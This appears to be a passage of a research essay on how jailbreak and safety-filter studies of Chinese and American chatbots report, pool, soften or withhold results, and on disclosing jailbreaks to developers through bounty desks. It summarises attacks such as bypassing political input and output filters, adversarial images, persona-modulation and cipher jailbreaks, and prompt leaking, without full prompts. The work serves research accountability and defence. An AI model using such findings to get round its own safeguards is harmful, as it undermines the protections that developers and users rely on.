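The researchers got past the filters for every question they had seen blocked, 41 different questions at input and 197 at output. They distinguish this from jailbreaking because they bypassed software around the model, not the model's refusal training. They found that every question blocked at input contained a term or combination of terms that triggered the filter by itself. The input filters therefore behaved much like the keyword lists that Chinese platforms have used for years.

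A company has good reason to extend a filter list quickly when the gap is political, because Chinese law holds it responsible for its service's output. Like any filter change, the new entries do not make the model itself any less likely to help with fraud or violence.

A pooled success rate can hide whether a company has improved its safety safeguards or only its political filter. Suppose a test has 50 questions about harm and 50 about politics, and a service gives 30 unsafe answers in each group, a rate of 60%. The company then extends its list of political keywords, and the unsafe political answers drop from 30 to 3. The overall rate falls to 33%, and the company can truthfully announce that it has cut unsafe answers by almost half, even though the rate for questions about harm is still 60%.

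Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing the number of questions and unsafe answers in each category. If a paper gives only one figure for all categories, a later drop in that figure is weak evidence that anyone has repaired a harm safeguard.

### Whether to report a gap in a political filter

Reporting a gap in a harm safeguard to its developer helps protect the public. Deng and colleagues reported their successful jailbreaks to the providers, and since their attacks covered only harm, they had little reason to hesitate. If researchers report a gap in a political filter, however, they help the company stop people from reading about their own government.

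No public record was found of what Ablove and colleagues decided about notifying the five companies. Their ethics section covers the load on the companies' servers and the use of laboratory computers for the tests, but neither the paper nor the slides mention notification. They may have contacted the companies without saying so. They published their data, including the recorded responses, so the companies can look up the gaps themselves.

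The main argument against a private report is that whoever files it is doing unpaid work for the censor. Xiao Qiang, a co-author of the paper, explains in Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) that language models could help the state control information more efficiently and precisely than keyword lists and human reviewers do. A list of sensitive questions that got through is useful for training such a model. Public test sets carry the same risk. Wang and colleagues released their questions partly to help models resist similar prompts, and they acknowledge that the region-specific ones might serve political propaganda. They don't discuss that a developer could use those questions, with judging rules based on the official position, to train a model to withhold accurate information.

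There are also arguments for reporting such a leak. A company may use the same software to filter both political and harmful content, so a flaw that exposes a banned news story could also expose instructions for a weapon. The leak might also endanger users in China, because their computers receive forbidden text and links that the users never see. And if researchers report only the weaknesses they want repaired, companies may begin to distrust those reports too. Staying silent also achieves less when the researchers publish, because the company will read the paper eventually, and a private report mostly gives it an earlier start on a repair.

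The argument from shared software is the strongest of these, but it depends on whether dangerous text reaches the browser as well as political text. Researchers can check by asking harmful questions as well as political ones. If dangerous text does get through, they can report the leak with a harmful example and leave out the political questions. The repair would probably close the political leak too, and researchers would have to accept that. If only political text gets through, as in the cases that Ablove and colleagues documented, a report would do little for public safety and would make the censorship more effective.

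Some questions don't fit neatly into either group. A ban on content that harms "national unity" can cover both a call to attack an ethnic minority and a peaceful argument for independence. Researchers can't tell from the category name in a paper which of these a service let through, so they have to read the questions and answers before they decide what to report.

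## Reading how results were presented, withheld or softened

Outsiders often can't read the questions and answers behind a rate, because researchers publish only part of what they collected. Their choice of what to publish can make one company look better or worse than another. Anyone with the paper can check:

- whether the researchers name the models or write "a domestic model"
- whether they give each model its own rate or one average for a group
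- whose answers they print as examples
- which test questions they release
- which company the title names, and whether it calls the work an attack or a safety evaluation
- whether the Chinese and English versions differ

Researchers soften a result when they present it in a way that makes a company look better than the full data would. They can do this by accident, so a reader should establish whether it happened before asking why.

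### JADE's rates and released questions

On JADE's English website, Zhang and colleagues name all 18 models they tested, but their table of results has only three rates for each group.

| Group | Models | Average unsafe rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight | 8 | 74.13% | 49.00% | 93.50% |
| English-language commercial | 4 | 74.38% | 35.00% | 91.25% |
| Chinese commercial | 6 | 77.50% | 56.00% | 90.00% |

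The table doesn't give individual results for the Chinese companies or for the four English-language models (ChatGPT, Claude, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's LLaMA 2). If the average gives each model equal weight, the four English-language rates add up to 297.5. The lowest is 35 and the highest is 91.25, which leaves 171.25 for the other two. Neither can exceed 91.25, so each must be at least 80. One American model was therefore far more resistant than the other three, and its developer lost some good publicity because the table doesn't identify it.

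The same arithmetic is less informative about the Chinese services. The four in the middle average about 80%, but any one of them could be between 56% and 90%. The table doesn't support a statement such as "Doubao failed 77.5% of the time". Readers who want a particular company's rate can also check the paper's charts, which may show figures the table omits, or otherwise ask the team.

In the December 2023 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues offer sample questions generated for the English-language commercial models and the Chinese open-weight models, but none for the Chinese commercial services. The abstract, as copied on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, instead lists questions for "open-sourced English" models, which looks like a slip because the study had no such group. Readers can write to the team for more questions, according to the website, so the missing set may be available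 on request.

SourcePulse's *jade-db*, an outside summary of the project's repository, lists three files of Chinese questions and one of English questions. According to SourcePulse, the team left politically sensitive questions out of the public files because of regulations and gives an email address for anyone who wants them. Those regulations can't fully explain why the set for Chinese commercial services is missing, because the team could have removed its political questions and released the ones about crime, civil wrongs and bias.

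Keeping the set private probably gave the companies limited protection. ChatGLM and Baichuan models appear in both Chinese groups, and questions that got past one model in a group usually got past others. Some of the released Chinese questions may well have worked on the commercial services too.

The printed examples also favour the Chinese companies. The captions name only foreign services, even for the example in Chinese, so a reader who skims the paper will see foreign products giving bad answers and Chinese companies only as names in a list.

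*JADE-DB* (张, 潘 and 杨, 2024), a later paper by the same three researchers, describes the test set in a Chinese computing journal. Its abstract names no company and gives the average for each group as "over 70%". The text of the English abstract names no company either, so the omission isn't evidence of softening for Chinese readers.

The Chinese abstract of *JADE-DB* reports a rate of 违规, or rule violations, while the English abstract reports an "unsafe generation ratio". The Chinese term is arguably more accurate, since one of the four categories consists of breaches of political rules. It is also no gentler on the companies, and may worry them more than "unsafe" does, because a Chinese regulator can punish a company for breaking rules.

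Whether a paper counts as an attack or a safety evaluation can depend on who classifies it. In their introduction, *亦正亦邪大模型* (2024), the journal issue's editors place *JADE-DB* under safety evaluation, but a few pages earlier, in a passage on malicious attacks, they cite the English JADE paper as an example of a jailbreak method. Since they give the same work both labels, a mild title is poor evidence that researchers wanted to protect anyone.

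The later JADE releases, 3.0 to 5.0, deal with safety training, looking up safety regulations, and image generators. No public record was found of a release giving a separate rate for each of the six Chinese services. As of August 2026, the team's Hugging Face page, under the name Whitzard AI, described a plan to release open datasets but had none to download.

### A title about Bard and an 86% rate for ERNIE Bot

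In September 2023, a team from Tsinghua University and the Beijing company RealAI used 100 altered pictures to test whether chatbots would misidentify what was in them. The team added GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model, in October. The paper's title, *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023), names only Bard, although another chatbot did worse.

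| Service | Wrong on original pictures | Wrong on altered pictures | Refused altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 0% | 22% | 5% |
| Bing Chat | 2% | 26% | 30% |
| GPT-4V | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot | 4% | 86% | 0% |

Chance can't explain ERNIE Bot's last place, because the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 78% to 91%, and GPT-4V's from about 36% to 55%. Refusals matter more for the order at the top. Bing Chat declined to describe 30 of the altered pictures and was wrong about 26 of the 70 it described, or 37%. Bard was wrong about 23% of the pictures it described.

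Dong and colleagues counted a success only when a chatbot got the main object in a picture wrong, as when ERNIE Bot took a cup of coffee for a watch, so the 86% is not a jailbreak rate. A wrong description may be a security problem in some products, but it isn't prohibited content. The team tested two safeguards, one against pictures of faces and one against violent or sexual pictures, but only on Bard, so the study contains no evidence about whether ERNIE Bot's safeguards would have withstood attack.

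Dong and colleagues were open about ERNIE Bot everywhere but the title. The abstract gives its 86% rate, and the main text calls it the least robust of the services. They also print two of its wrong answers in Chinese. Their code repository, *Attack Bard* (2023), lists ERNIE Bot's rate and offers altered pictures for download. They presented the work at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and kept ERNIE Bot's rate in that abstract too.

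A title about Bard also fits most of the researchers' work. They tried a second method on Bard, varied the wording of the request and tested its two safeguards, whereas they gave ERNIE Bot one batch of 100 pictures. Still, someone who saw only the title in a reference list would not know that the paper covered a Chinese product.

Newspaper readers could easily have missed ERNIE Bot as well. The South China Morning Post named ChatGPT in its headline, *Chinese scientists’ attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots*, and Bard and Bing Chat in the lines beneath it. Baidu appears near the top, in a list of affected companies. The article reports that 38% of images got past Bard's face detector, choosing the highest of four results (the others were 4%, 7% and 8%), and puts this before ERNIE Bot's far worse 86%, which comes much further down.

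The Decoder, a technology news site, put ERNIE Bot's last place and its 86% figure near the start of its report. But it introduced the study as showing how easily safety mechanisms can be bypassed, so readers could have taken the 86% for a jailbreak rate, which would be unfair to Baidu.

### Leaderboards that anonymise or stop

A leaderboard, unlike a paper, is useful only if somebody keeps testing new models. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, reports that he looked at three Chinese safety leaderboards in mid-2025 and found little follow-through.

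The benchmarking group SuperCLUE launched SuperCLUE-Safety in September 2023 and published initial results. The group last added models to it in January 2024, but kept updating its other benchmarks at least weekly. Ding did find a September 2024 news article about the safety performance of AndesGPT, a model from the phone maker OPPO. A company has a strong reason to publicise a good score, so a reader who relies on such articles will mostly hear about successes.

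Flames, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, tests whether a model's answers match a set of values. The developers released it in November 2023 and last updated its repository on 11 December. A year and a half later, the leaderboard still showed the results from that time. Newer models had long since replaced the ones listed, so nobody could use it to check whether a company had repaired anything.

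The third leaderboard comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank. CAICT works with an industry association, which helps it persuade companies to take part. It was still publishing results every quarter in 2025, but it did not publicly attach scores to companies. In the last quarter of 2024, for instance, it ran attacks against seven language models and nine models that also handle images, but a developer's customers couldn't tell from the published scores how its model had done.

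ChinAI said that CAICT's tests had also narrowed, since the first update of 2025 covered only hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Ding later withdrew that claim in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* because he had missed the published results of a set of detailed coding tests.

In those coding tests, from July 2025, CAICT assessed two DeepSeek models, nine Qwen models and four GLM models. It rated one a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. At least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have been rated medium or high, because only four models in total did better than medium. The same can't be concluded of any DeepSeek or Zhipu model, because either company's models could all have been among those four.

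CAICT's other figures can be harder to use. In a November 2025 report, it described a 200% rise in harmful output from "a domestic reasoning large model" under attack. A 200% rise means the rate tripled, which could be from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%. Without the model's name or the starting rate, nobody outside CAICT can check the result or repeat the test on a later version.

CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in the same report, which said that a joint test with Ant Group had found sensitive material in 6% of the model's reasoning. R1 was by then the best-known Chinese model, and because its weights were public, CAICT didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation to test it. CAICT has more reason to withhold the name of a model that a company has submitted for assessment, because the company can decline to submit the next one. Rivalry is another possible reason for naming R1, since Ant is an affiliate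 of Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete with DeepSeek's.

ChinAI reports that companies could register their models for the 2026 round of testing in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise results. If CAICT publishes only the certificates, a company without one may have failed or never registered.

### Why researchers might hold something back

Preventing misuse doesn't explain JADE's choices very well, though it is a good reason to withhold questions that work. Zhang and colleagues released questions generated to break ChatGPT, Claude and other commercial models, and those models gave unsafe answers to about 74% of them. Any worry about strangers using the questions applied to these foreign services too. The team may have thought questions in Chinese would do more harm in China, but then the Chinese questions for open-weight models should have worried them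 as well. Preventing misuse is also a weak reason for pooling the rates, because an attacker learns little from a percentage.

Legal caution is the stated reason for at least one omission, the political questions missing from JADE's public files. There is little other evidence for it. Researchers in China regularly attach safety results to company names, as Tong and colleagues did for Doubao, Qwen, Kimi and others. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan-led study, names Alibaba and ByteDance products in its title, next to American ones. Researchers also name companies in Chinese. *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* (蒋, 李 and 苗, 2024), a Chinese-language report from a Shenzhen institute of the University of Hong Kong, ranked 14 models partly on safety and responsibility. A general prohibition on naming companies is therefore unlikely, though a particular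 university's lawyers may still advise against it.

Two of the same researchers show a milder kind of caution in *多模态人工智能模型*, a later Chinese-language column on image generators (蒋, 李 and colleagues). The column names the three best performers on safety, GPT-4o, Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its opening summary refers to the weak performers only as "some popular models". Favourable mentions are unlikely to draw complaints.

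Ties between researchers and companies are common enough to check for. *M3-SafetyBench*, a Chinese safety test by 杨, 程 and colleagues, declares a grant from a research fund connected with Ant Group and lists a technology company among its affiliations. JADE's website and journal abstract mention no money from a tested company, but researchers usually declare funding elsewhere in a paper. The journal issue that carried *JADE-DB* also carried an article by staff of Zhipu, which JADE had tested, but this shows only that the editors wanted to publish both.

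A tie can also push researchers towards harsher results. RealAI sells AI security, so it gains when a study shows that well-known chatbots are easy to fool. CAICT's relevant tie is its dependence on companies that volunteer their models. I expect anonymity makes them more willing, but confirming that CAICT promised it for this reason would require seeing its participation terms.

A wish for an international audience could explain both the title about Bard and JADE's foreign examples. In 2023 far more people outside China had heard of ChatGPT and Bard than of ERNIE Bot, and a researcher who wants to be cited abroad will lead with the familiar name. The same wish probably explains the headline about ChatGPT, but it would not explain JADE's unreleased questions, because foreign researchers would have had at least as much use for them as Chinese ones.

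Ordinary academic habit explains much of how these results were presented. Research groups often stop maintaining a test once they have published it, because updating an old leaderboard rarely leads to a new paper. Groups outside China also anonymise scores. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark discussed earlier, did so in an early test in Simplified Chinese. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* attributes this to the test still being in development. JADE's pooled table looks like habit too, because it treats American and Chinese companies alike.

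That leaves JADE's missing question set and its choice of examples as the two places where Chinese commercial services fared better than foreign ones. Caution about domestic companies is a plausible reason for both, but a preference for examples that foreign readers would recognise could also explain at least the choice of examples. The published material is not enough to determine the reason.

Better evidence of motive would have to come from the people involved. A researcher might explain the decision, or a contract might give a company the right to approve a paper before publication. Successive drafts can also help if a company's name or rate disappears from one to the next, and public preprint archives usually keep the earlier versions. Readers can also ask the team for its per-company rates. A team that sends them to anyone who asks is hardly hiding them, but if it shares the foreign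 rates and refuses to share the Chinese ones, it should explain why.

A survey of many papers could reveal a pattern in whose harmful answers get printed. Suppose 20 papers by Chinese teams each tested Chinese and foreign services but printed harmful answers from only one of the two groups, and 15 printed only foreign answers. If each choice were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time. The surveyor would still need to make the same count for papers by teams outside China. If those teams also mostly printed ChatGPT's answers, its fame is enough to explain both groups' choices.

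## Finding out whether the developer was told

When researchers withhold the questions that worked, as the JADE team did for the Chinese commercial services, they prevent strangers from misusing them, but the companies can't learn from the questions unless somebody sends them to the companies privately. The paper is often the only public evidence of whether anybody did. Papers range from not mentioning it to describing a dated exchange with a named company.

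### A scale for disclosure statements

A five-step code makes papers comparable.

| Code | What the paper contains | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No statement about telling anyone | Nothing |
| 1 | A general promise of responsible use or disclosure | Nothing |
| 2 | A claim that the researchers told "the providers", without names | Nothing, except by asking the researchers |
| 3 | A named company and a date | The company can confirm or deny it |
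| 4 | A named company's reply or fix | What the company replied or changed |

The code reflects what the researchers wrote, which may differ from what they did. A team that sent Baidu a full report but didn't mention it in its paper would get a 0, the same as a team that told nobody.

*EasyJailbreak* (2024), a software framework for running jailbreak attacks, gets a 1. Its ethics statement endorses responsible disclosure, so that developers can act before publication, but describes no report to any developer. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023) gets a 2, because the researchers write that they informed the organisations responsible for the models they attacked. Those models were GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna, so a reader can guess who the organisations were, but can't tell when or how they were told.

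*No, of Course I Can!* (2025) gets a 4. The researchers reported their attack to OpenAI on 17 January 2025 and filed a formal security bug six days later. OpenAI acknowledged the weakness and paid them a bounty on 21 February. OpenAI and Anthropic each endorsed a short statement for the paper, confirming that they had seen the work and agreed to its publication.

Each company needs its own code, because a single code for the whole paper would hide differences in how the companies responded. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reported to OpenAI through a dedicated form on 20 May 2026 and had replies within days, which is a 4. It reported to Google twice on the same day, through the reporting function in Gemini, and got no reply, which is a 3. Anthropic gave no useful answer at first, but individual safety researchers, contacted at addresses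 found on the company's papers, promised to pass the report on, which is also a 4.

Some statements don't fit the scale neatly. *Dark LLMs* (2025) says the researchers contacted several leading providers and got either no answer or a reply that jailbreaks fell outside the company's bounty program. The paper gets a 2 because it names none of the companies, so nobody can check the replies. *ADVERSA* (2026) states that no vendor received notice before publication, so it needs its own code, N for "not told". An N is more useful to a reader than a 0, which leaves open whether the researchers made a report without mentioning it or never made one.

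### Where to look

Disclosure statements aren't always under "Ethics". Deng and colleagues put one of theirs in the experiment setup, in a paragraph about collecting results, and other teams use a "Broader Impact" section or an appendix. The quickest way to find one is to search the whole file for "disclos", "report", "notif", "vendor" and "provider", or, in a Chinese paper, for 披露 (disclose), 通报 (notify) and 厂商 (vendor).

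The final conference version may include a statement that the preprint lacked, because reviewers sometimes ask for one. The title can also change. MasterKey first circulated in July 2023 as *Jailbreaker*, so a search for the later title may miss the earlier draft.

A repository's front page is worth checking because the researchers can edit it after publication, for example to add the date of a fix. They may thank a company's security team in the paper's acknowledgements, which can also show who paid for the work. Yang and colleagues thank a data company in Hefei for its support, but they didn't test that company's models. If readers find no mention of a report in any of these places, they can write to the corresponding author.

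### Did MasterKey's authors tell Baidu?

Deng and colleagues claim in four places to have reported their findings, with slightly different wording each time. In the abstract, they say they told "the affected service providers". In the introduction, they say they told "the respective service providers" promptly after each successful attack. The recipients are "the developers of the evaluated LLM chatbots" in the experiment setup and just "the providers" in the conclusion.

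None of these phrases names a company, and they conflict on whether Baidu was included. ERNIE answered some of the translated attacks, so Baidu was an affected provider in the ordinary sense, and the introduction counts ERNIE among the five chatbots evaluated. However, the sentence about "evaluated" chatbots comes just after a list of evaluation targets that includes only GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bing Chat and Bard. ERNIE appears later, in a supplementary test of whether the prompts also worked in Chinese. If Deng and colleagues wrote the disclosure sentence before they ran that test, it wouldn't cover Baidu.

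MasterKey gets a 2 for OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and "unclear" for Baidu, because the text doesn't establish whether Baidu was told. Deng and colleagues also say they were working with the developers on possible defences, which could have justified a 4 if they had named a developer or described its reply.

Deng and colleagues decided not to publish their full set of jailbreak prompts before the issues had been "properly addressed". In ERNIE's case, Baidu would have had to know about the issue first, which is another reason to ask whether the team told the company. The team could clear this up by stating whether they wrote to Baidu, through which channel and on what date.

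### Five papers on hosted Chinese models

Five papers from 2023 to 2025 show how the scale applies to research on hosted Chinese models. They came from a search for studies that tested at least one such model with harmful requests or jailbreaks. The five are MasterKey, JADE, the study of Qwen-plus by Yang and colleagues, and two other papers, both from 2025.

For *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2025), Huang, Yang and colleagues collected 38,400 responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Qwen-Max was the easiest to jailbreak and GPT-4o the hardest, and all four were easier to jailbreak in Chinese than in English. In *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts* (2025), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues focused on OpenAI's models, then extended their attacks to Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek.

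Universities in mainland China led three of the five studies: Fudan (JADE), Anhui University (Yang and colleagues) and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues). MasterKey's team was mostly in Singapore, and Huang and colleagues work in Sydney and Tokyo. The sample excludes JailBench, by Liu and colleagues, because all the Chinese models it tested were downloadable.

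| Paper | Chinese targets | American targets | Disclosure statement | Code | What the researchers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | ERNIE | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, Bing Chat | Told the "providers" | 2 (Baidu unclear) | A few examples; the full set withheld |
| *JADE* | Six commercial services | ChatGPT, Claude, PaLM 2, LLaMA 2 | None in the abstract or introduction | 0 (provisional) | Samples for other model groups; more on request |
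| Yang and colleagues | Qwen-plus | None | None | 0 | Printed examples; no download link |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | None in the introduction, discussion or conclusion | 0 (provisional) | Test questions, in an appendix |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek | OpenAI models, Gemini, Claude | None in the ethics statement | 0 | Full prompts in appendices; code and data promised |

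Only one of the five papers contains a claim that the researchers told anyone. The other four score 0. No paper scores 3 or 4. Two of the zeros are provisional because a sentence in an appendix or a later version could raise them.

The counts describe only these five papers, because a search doesn't produce a random sample and five is a very small number. Even if 45% of all papers on hosted Chinese models named a recipient, a random sample of five would contain no such paper about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

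Before coding a paper, a reader has to establish which companies' models it attacked, because it may also name models used for other purposes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used ByteDance's Doubao-lite-32k and a MiniMax model to judge whether text was harmful, partly because these models were good at spotting adult content. Doubao flagged 80% of the adult prompts in one test set, while GPT-4o flagged 12%. Since the ByteDance and MiniMax models were judges rather than targets, the lack of a report to those companies is not evidence of a failure to disclose. Yang and colleagues likewise used Kimi to help write test prompts, but the only hosted model they attacked was Qwen-plus.

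Four of the papers tested both Chinese and American models, so it is possible to check whether the researchers treated the two groups of companies alike. Three of them mention no report to either group in the parts that were coded. For example, Huang and colleagues hope their results will raise awareness among developers and policymakers, but don't describe sending the results to Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI or Google.

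MasterKey is the only one of the four papers that may have treated American and Chinese developers differently. Its disclosure claim clearly covers the American companies but may not cover Baidu. This is weak evidence of a double standard, because ERNIE was a late and small addition to the study and Baidu may have received a report too.

### Why researchers may not mention a report

Some researchers leave out disclosure because nobody asked them about it. Security conferences generally expect people who find a flaw in a live product to deal with disclosure. Machine-learning conferences more often ask broadly about ethics or social impact, and researchers can answer fully without mentioning the developer. In their ethics statement, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues say that the harmful examples are for research only and identify the existing datasets they reused, but they do not mention the companies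 whose models they broke.

The paper by Yang and colleagues appeared in a companion volume of the ACM Web Conference and has no ethics section. JADE circulated as a preprint, which needs no conference's approval. MasterKey, the only paper in the sample with a disclosure claim, was written for NDSS, a security conference. The Michigan and Berkeley study of political filters also appeared at NDSS but contains no such claim, so publication at a security conference does not guarantee a disclosure statement. Conferences also revise their rules, so judging a 2023 paper fairly requires checking that year's call for papers.

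Other researchers see jailbreaks as a known limit of the technology, with no particular fault to report. *ADVERSA* says its author did not tell Anthropic, Google or OpenAI because the framings that worked were already widely known and not specific to any of the models. The JADE team might have reasoned similarly, since they trace the weakness to the endless variety of human language, but they don't give this as a reason for not reporting it.

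Past experience can also discourage reporting. *Dark LLMs* describes contacting several companies and getting little response, and readers may decide that a report isn't worth the trouble. This explains why a team might not report a jailbreak, but it doesn't excuse leaving an attempt out of the paper. A company's failure to reply is useful information, and one sentence is enough to record it.

Researchers may think a formal report is pointless if a co-author works at the company whose model they tested. If an Alibaba employee helps write a paper on Qwen, somebody at Alibaba already knows the result, though not necessarily anyone who can change the model. The affiliations on the first page usually reveal such a tie. None of the five papers in this sample lists an author at a company whose model it attacked, so such ties don't explain the zeros.

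With open weights, it may be unclear whom to tell, since thousands of people could be running copies. The original developer is still an obvious choice because it can repair the next release. The persona-modulation team say they informed the organisations behind all three models they attacked, including Vicuna, which could be downloaded.

DeepSeek-R1 is available both as published weights and through DeepSeek's own API. Huang and colleagues nevertheless call it a closed-source model. They tested it through an API and cite DeepSeek's guide to making API calls, which suggests that they used DeepSeek's service. If so, DeepSeek ran both the model and any filters around it, and the researchers knew whom to tell.

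### The case for telling the developer

The best evidence that reports lead to repairs comes from flaws other than jailbreaks. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that many apps built on language models would reveal their hidden instructions. The researchers contacted 368 app developers directly, and many of those who replied were surprised that outsiders could read the instructions. Some then removed personal information. The developer of a popular travel-planning app had left an access key for the Amap map service in the instructions, and cancelled it after hearing from the researchers. The platforms hosting the apps also acknowledged the reports, but had not yet told the researchers what they would change.

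*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a flaw that could let an eavesdropper infer the subject of an encrypted chat. The researchers began notifying 28 model providers in June 2025 and held back publication until November. OpenAI and xAI had dealt with the flaw by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Others declined to act or never answered despite several reminders. The disclosure section names only the four companies that made changes, so it doesn't show whether any Chinese provider received a report or how it responded.

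These successes may not carry over to jailbreaks. A developer can cancel a leaked key in a minute, but has no equally quick way to stop a model from complying with well-disguised requests. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks* calls jailbreak findings inherently complex to fix. OpenAI thanked the researchers and passed their report to the responsible teams, but the paper describes no repair. Even so, a developer can write a filter rule in hours and use the report to test its next model.

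The argument that a method is already well known is also weaker than it looks. A developer may know that role play sometimes gets past refusals without knowing which requests succeed on its current version, or how often. *ADVERSA* sensibly leaves out the exact prompts and offers them to researchers who ask. But without a private report, the three companies didn't have them before publication either.

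Baidu, ByteDance and the other four Chinese companies were best placed to use JADE's unpublished questions, but they would have had to request them if the team didn't send them privately.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues print their complete attack prompts, so unless they also wrote to the companies privately, developers and attackers got them on the same day. The researchers had time to give notice, since their first experiments on OpenAI's models took place around May 2025 and a second round in September. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that in ordinary software security, researchers commonly give a vendor a fixed period to prepare a fix, often 90 days. A 90-day period would have fitted between the two rounds.

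Telling the developer doesn't have to delay a paper. If an attack is already circulating, the researchers can write to the company on the day they publish and attach the prompts and model responses that the public version leaves out. For a hosted Chinese model, they should also give the access route, the model version and the test dates, so the company can tell whether the problem is in its own service or a reseller's. This might take an afternoon. The paper needs only one sentence about it, giving the company's name, the date it was told and whether anyone replied.

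## Where a report can go and what the rules require

Researchers can report a jailbreak of a Chinese chat model to the company, a national vulnerability database, an outside reporting programme or a regulator. Most of these routes were designed for conventional software flaws, such as a bug that lets a stranger read someone else's messages. A jailbreak usually gives the attacker only text in their own chat window, so the recipient may decide the report belongs elsewhere.

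### The company's own desk

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and makes the Hunyuan models, publishes both its bounty policy and its scoring rules. The *Bounty Policy* (2025) directs anyone who finds a vulnerability to Tencent's security response centre, TSRC, and says that payments abroad take longer because they go through another company. *TSRC 漏洞处理和评分标准* (2025), the standard for handling and scoring reports, applies to everything submitted through the centre's platform. Tencent issued the first version in October 2012, revised it three times in the next five months, and had reached version 3.5 by June 2025. Because the rules change, researchers should save a copy the day they report.

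Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance also run security response centres, but these may not accept jailbreak reports. The quickest way to check is to search a centre's current rules for 越狱 (jailbreak), 提示词注入 (prompt injection), 内容安全 (content safety) and 大模型 (large model). If the rules cover only flaws that expose accounts or data, a jailbreak report will probably earn no reward, though staff may still pass it to the model team.

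Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek are much younger companies, but under Chinese law they too must accept vulnerability reports. *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a summary by the American bounty platform HackerOne, quotes Article 5 of China's 2021 vulnerability rules, which requires product providers and network operators to keep a channel open for reports and to keep a log of those they receive for at least six months. A researcher who wants a company to confirm that a report arrived should therefore ask within that time. It is less clear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under these rules.

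*LLM应用安全探索* (高), an undated set of slides from a Baidu attack-testing team, shows how a company may sort reports. It lists content problems, such as illegal or biased answers, separately from flaws in the system around the model, such as a shared conversation that steals the login of whoever opens it, or a route from the chatbot into the provider's internal network. If a jailbreak leads to a system flaw like these, the researcher should say so in the first line of the report, because a bounty desk will recognise it at once.

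The slides also suggest why a company might want reports of plain jailbreaks. 高 lists several weaknesses of red-teaming (testing by simulated attack), including heavy reliance on old, fixed test material and slow adoption of new attack methods. Products with a graphical interface needed mostly manual testing. An outsider who sends a new attack, with the exact messages and responses, gives a red team with these weaknesses the new test material it lacks.

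### What 264 AI vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines how AI companies handle reports from outsiders. The three University of Edinburgh researchers took 264 companies from nine product lists compiled by the market research firm Gartner. They searched bounty platforms, the web and security.txt, a file websites use to publish a security contact, for each company's policy on such reports, then checked the company's own site. The paper appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference.

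The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 companies gave only an email address or similar contact. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some channels, but say that anyone else trying to report a flaw would have had the same trouble finding them.

Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text into 422 passages, and two of the researchers independently classified a random 100. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The table shows how often companies accepted or excluded some common kinds of flaw.

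| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Of the 11 policies that mention jailbreaks, three (27%) expressly accept reports of them. Those three make up about 1% of all 264 companies. Most of the 253 companies outside the 11 either have no policy or leave the question open, though a few companies in the study, such as Tripadvisor, refuse all reports of attacks on their AI systems.

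Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. A jailbreak doesn't affect the service's other users, but it can harm people outside the session, such as someone who loses money to a fraud planned with a chatbot. The difficulty of complete prevention is a good reason not to promise perfect resistance, but reports are still worth accepting because a change that cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 5% is useful.

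Companies may still read jailbreak reports that earn no bounty. Eight companies, including OpenAI, directed reports of AI problems to a separate form or address that offered no reward. Anthropic went further and extended its bounty programme to attacks on its model's safeguards.

The study's sample includes DeepSeek and Huawei, but Piao and colleagues give no separate figures for Chinese firms. They class Huawei as "silent", along with 114 other companies whose policies don't mention AI flaws. This doesn't necessarily mean that a company will refuse to act on such flaws. Cursor, an AI coding tool in the same group, has repaired some.

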